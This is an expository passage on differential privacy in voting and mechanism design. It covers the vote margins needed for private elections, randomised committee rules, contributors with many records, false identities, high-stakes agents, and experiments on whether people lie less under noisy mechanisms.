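Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, calculate how close a race can be. They measure closeness by the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who would have to change their ballots to change the winner. In a race between two candidates, this is about half the lead. Their method gives the true winner a score of 0 and every other candidate a score of minus the margin, then draws a candidate with the exponential mechanism. With m candidates, it elects the true winner with probability at least 1 − γ if the margin is at least

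2 ln((m+1)/γ)/ε + 1.

For 100 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, the margin is 1,523 voters. It doesn't depend on the number of people voting, so it is 1% of an electorate of 152,000 but about 0.015% of an electorate of ten million.

Half that margin, about 760, is enough. The formula for the exponential mechanism includes a factor of 2 because a report could lower one option's weight and raise the total weight at the same time. No ballot can do both here, because the winner's score is always 0 and all the losers have the same score. The designer can therefore drop the 2 and keep the same ε.

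No ε-private method can do much better. Imagine 100 elections with 2t voters each. All the voters in an election rank the same candidate first, and that candidate is different in each election. The margin in each is at least t. Changing 2t ballots turns any of these elections into any other, so under ε-privacy a candidate's chance of winning can fall by a factor of at most e^(2tε) from one election to another. If the method picks the right winner 95% of the time in every election, each of the other 99 candidates must have at least a 0.95 · e^(−2tε) chance of winning the first one. Those 99 chances can total at most 5%, so t must be at least about 377 when ε = 0.01. Hillebrand and colleagues prove a slightly looser general bound, ln(0.4m/γ)/(2ε), for every rule that elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

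A close race therefore needs more voters. For the method without the 2, 76,000 voters are enough if the margin is 1% of the electorate, 760,000 if it is 0.1%, and 7.6 million if it is 0.01%.

Privacy also rules out certain guarantees in voting. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) proves that no ε-private rule can always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head, or always reject a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. In a village of 1,000 voters who all prefer the same one of two candidates, with ε = 0.01, the other candidate still wins about 0.7% of the time. The paper also shows that every ε-private rule limits manipulation in a way that doesn't depend on a utility scale. For any given candidate, a voter's chance of getting that candidate or someone she likes better is at least e^(−ε) times as high with an honest ballot as with any other ballot.

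The voting rule makes little difference to the margin that privacy requires, but it can make the private calculation infeasible. Under the single transferable vote, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and pass those votes on. Counting the votes is easy without privacy, but Hillebrand and colleagues prove that no fast private algorithm can match the general threshold for this rule, assuming a standard conjecture about hard computing problems.

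Voters who don't trust the officials can randomise their own ballots, but the required margin grows in proportion to √n/ε. Suppose a million people choose between two candidates with ε = 0.1. Each voter reports her true choice with about 52.5% probability and the other candidate otherwise. For the officials to identify the leading candidate 95% of the time, the lead must be about 33,000 votes, compared with about 60 when voters trust the officials with their true choices.

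### Committees and the value of slack

Near-ties do less damage when the designer has to satisfy a requirement instead of finding a maximum. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025), in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation*, study elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the rule fills k seats. They require the committee to satisfy at least justified representation, which means that if at least n/k of the n voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve a committee member.

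Under a rule without randomness, a seat can depend on one ballot. Suppose a million voters elect ten people, and exactly 100,000 voters approve Dora and nobody else. She must get a seat, but if one supporter changes her mind, the rule may drop her. Ten seats are enough to represent every group larger than one eleventh of the voters, about 91,000. Kehne and colleagues use this slack in a rule that gives a candidate some chance of a seat once her unrepresented supporters pass 91,000, and raises that chance steeply towards certainty at 100,000. The committee satisfies the requirement whatever the random draws.

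One voter can change the probabilities of the possible committees by at most about k³/n in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent whose utility lies between 0 and 1 can't gain more than this total change, so the bound on the gain from lying falls almost as fast as 1/n. This is faster than the 1/√n rate in the general tradeoff because the designer doesn't have to sacrifice anything the requirement protects.

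The constants are again large. With ten seats and 50 candidates, the proof guarantees a 1% limit on a voter's influence only with about 130 million voters. With five seats, it needs about 12 million. Kehne and colleagues also prove that under any rule that always satisfies justified representation, some voter can change a candidate's chance of a seat by about the number of seats divided by the number of voters. With ten seats, a 1% limit therefore requires at least about 900 voters, so the true requirement is somewhere between 900 and 130 million.

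They also show that such a rule can't be ε-private with δ = 0. Every committee is unacceptable for some set of ballots, and the rule must give it zero probability there. With δ = 0, its probability would then have to be zero for all ballots, so no committee could ever win. But the required δ can be tiny. With 10,000 voters, ten seats and ε = 0.01, it must be at least about 0.0000005, which hardly affects anyone's reason to be honest.

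### Agents who supply many records

The calculations so far assume that each agent submits one report. An agent who supplies k of the n records can change all of them together, as k colluding agents could, so the limit on her gain is about kε. A system that protects single records may therefore do nothing to restrain her.

Suppose a health agency publishes the average of a million readings between 0 and 1. Of these, 9,900 small clinics supply 100 readings each, and one hospital supplies the other 10,000. With ε = 0.1 for each reading, the added noise typically shifts the published average by about 0.00001. The hospital can move it by up to 0.01, a thousand times as much. The formal limit on the influence of a provider with k readings is kε, which is 1,000 for the hospital and too large to constrain it in practice.

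The direct remedy is to add K times as much noise to protect a user who supplies K records (*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, 2026). In the example, the noise would average 0.1 and make the result almost useless. Many designers instead keep a random subset of each user's records. This biases the result if people with many records differ from the rest, and it is harder to apply when one record belongs to several people (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025).

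Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, find the best way to limit large contributors when the data could be anything. Their method squeezes a large contributor's readings towards the middle of the range until their total can vary by no more than a threshold T. For a single average of readings between 0 and 1, T is the number of readings from the (2/ε)-th largest contributor. With ε = 0.1, this is the twentieth largest, a clinic with 100 readings, so T is 100 and the method squeezes the hospital's readings to between 0.495 and 0.505. The noise then averages 0.001 and the squeezing shifts the result by at most 0.005, so the total error is far below 0.1.

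The hospital's 10,000 readings now have no more influence than a clinic's 100, so the agency loses most of the information in them. If twenty hospitals were this large, the method would set T to 10,000 and leave their readings unchanged, because limiting the influence of all twenty would reduce accuracy more than the extra noise would.

Rameshwar and Tandon assume that the agency knows how many readings each contributor has. A hospital that can register as 100 clinics can evade the threshold.

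### False identities

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, discuss people who take part in auctions, rating systems and elections under several names. Computer scientists call these extra identities Sybils, and most mechanism design assumes they are impossible. Mazorra Roig (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, assigns a cost c to creating each new identity. This cost is infinite in ordinary mechanism design and usually zero in work on false names.

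The cost of an extra identity matters because a person with s extra identities has as much influence as s additional colluders. If her best and worst outcomes differ by W dollars, each extra identity raises the limit on her gain by at most Wε under an ε-private mechanism, so extra identities aren't profitable if each costs at least Wε. With $100 at stake and ε = 0.01, each identity has to cost at least $1. If it costs only a cent, ε has to be at most 0.0001, and keeping the loss below 1% with 100 outcomes then takes about 15 million people.

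If people can create identities for free, no positive ε is small enough for the guarantee to limit what they gain by misreporting. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee sets no useful limit for someone with 100 or more identities, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Adding honest people helps only if the designer uses the larger population to lower ε.

Exact truthfulness doesn't solve the problem either. A majority vote between two options gives everybody a reason to vote twice, even though nobody can gain by misstating her preference. If people can create as many identities as they like, any rule that treats the two options alike, and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes, must choose between them at random with equal probability whenever the voters disagree.

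### High stakes

The limit on the gain from lying also grows in proportion to what an agent has at stake. To keep the same limit for an agent with 50 times the usual stake, the designer has to divide ε by 50, and then needs 50 times as many agents for the same accuracy. The designer may not know that such an agent exists, since the agent has no reason to reveal her stake.

The table shows how many agents it takes to keep the limit on the gain at 1% of the usual stake and the loss below 1%, except where a row lists different values. The chance of failure is 5% in every row.

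| Situation | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 100 outcomes, one report each, equal stakes | 152,000 |
| A million outcomes | 336,000 |
| One agent can act as ten | 1.5 million |
| The best outcome leads by only 0.1% and has to win | 1.5 million |
| One agent has 50 times the usual stake | 7.6 million |
| One agent can act as ten and has 50 times the usual stake | 76 million |

In the third and last rows, the agent could be the leader of a group of ten, the owner of ten records, or a person with ten identities.

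### Do people lie less under such a mechanism?

No laboratory or field experiment appears to have tested whether people manipulate less when a mechanism is differentially private. Existing uses of differential privacy are a poor substitute for such a test, since many set ε far too high to limit lying. *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2022) reports an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US census and an ε of 16 per day in one Apple system. At ε = 16, the theory allows a liar to gain more than 99.9999% of the utility scale.

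Dekel and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to varying ε itself. Over seven rounds, 328 participants decided how much to contribute to a public good, and the researchers announced each contribution with more or less noise. When e^ε rose by 1%, making the announcements more revealing, contributions rose by about 0.07%. Participants therefore responded weakly to ε, but the experiment measured generosity, and participants had no information they could misreport.

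Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, also tested part of the argument. They used randomised response, a survey method in which chance decides whether a person answers a sensitive question or its opposite, and the interviewer doesn't know which. People with something to hide were more truthful than when asked directly, but many still lied, even when the payments made honesty an equilibrium. The answers carried less information overall, because the noise removed more than the extra honesty added.

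Noise can also fail to discourage strategic behavior. Prévotat, Terzopoulou and Zylbersztejn (2026), in *Strategizing under Rule and Vote Uncertainty*, expected people to vote more sincerely if a lottery chose between two voting rules, because the best strategy would be harder to work out. The lottery didn't have this effect and, if anything, encouraged strategic voting. This is only indirect evidence about differential privacy, since a lottery between two rules doesn't keep one ballot from deciding the result.

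Evidence on whether larger markets make people more truthful is mixed. In *Matching in the large*, truth-telling rose under deferred acceptance when the number of students per match went from 4 to 40, but fell under the Boston mechanism, where students can gain from a false report. The researchers then used computer players to raise the number to 4,000. When these players were honest, the increase in scale did not change how people responded to them.

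What people know about each other seems to matter more. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied Borda elections, in which a candidate gets more points the higher a voter ranks her. Surprisingly few voters manipulated, even when they knew the others' preferences, but many more did when they also knew the others' votes. Differential privacy is meant for situations where people know the others' votes, because it limits the gain from lying regardless of what the liar knows.

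Many people may report truthfully even without a strict limit on what they could gain by lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, who typically rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of the possible gain from lying, and this hardly changed when the payoffs were 500 times as large. If people behave the same way in markets, a possible gain of 1% would tempt few of them. But naming a low price to a seller may not feel like lying about a die roll, and a single agent with many records or identities can distort the result even if everyone else is honest.
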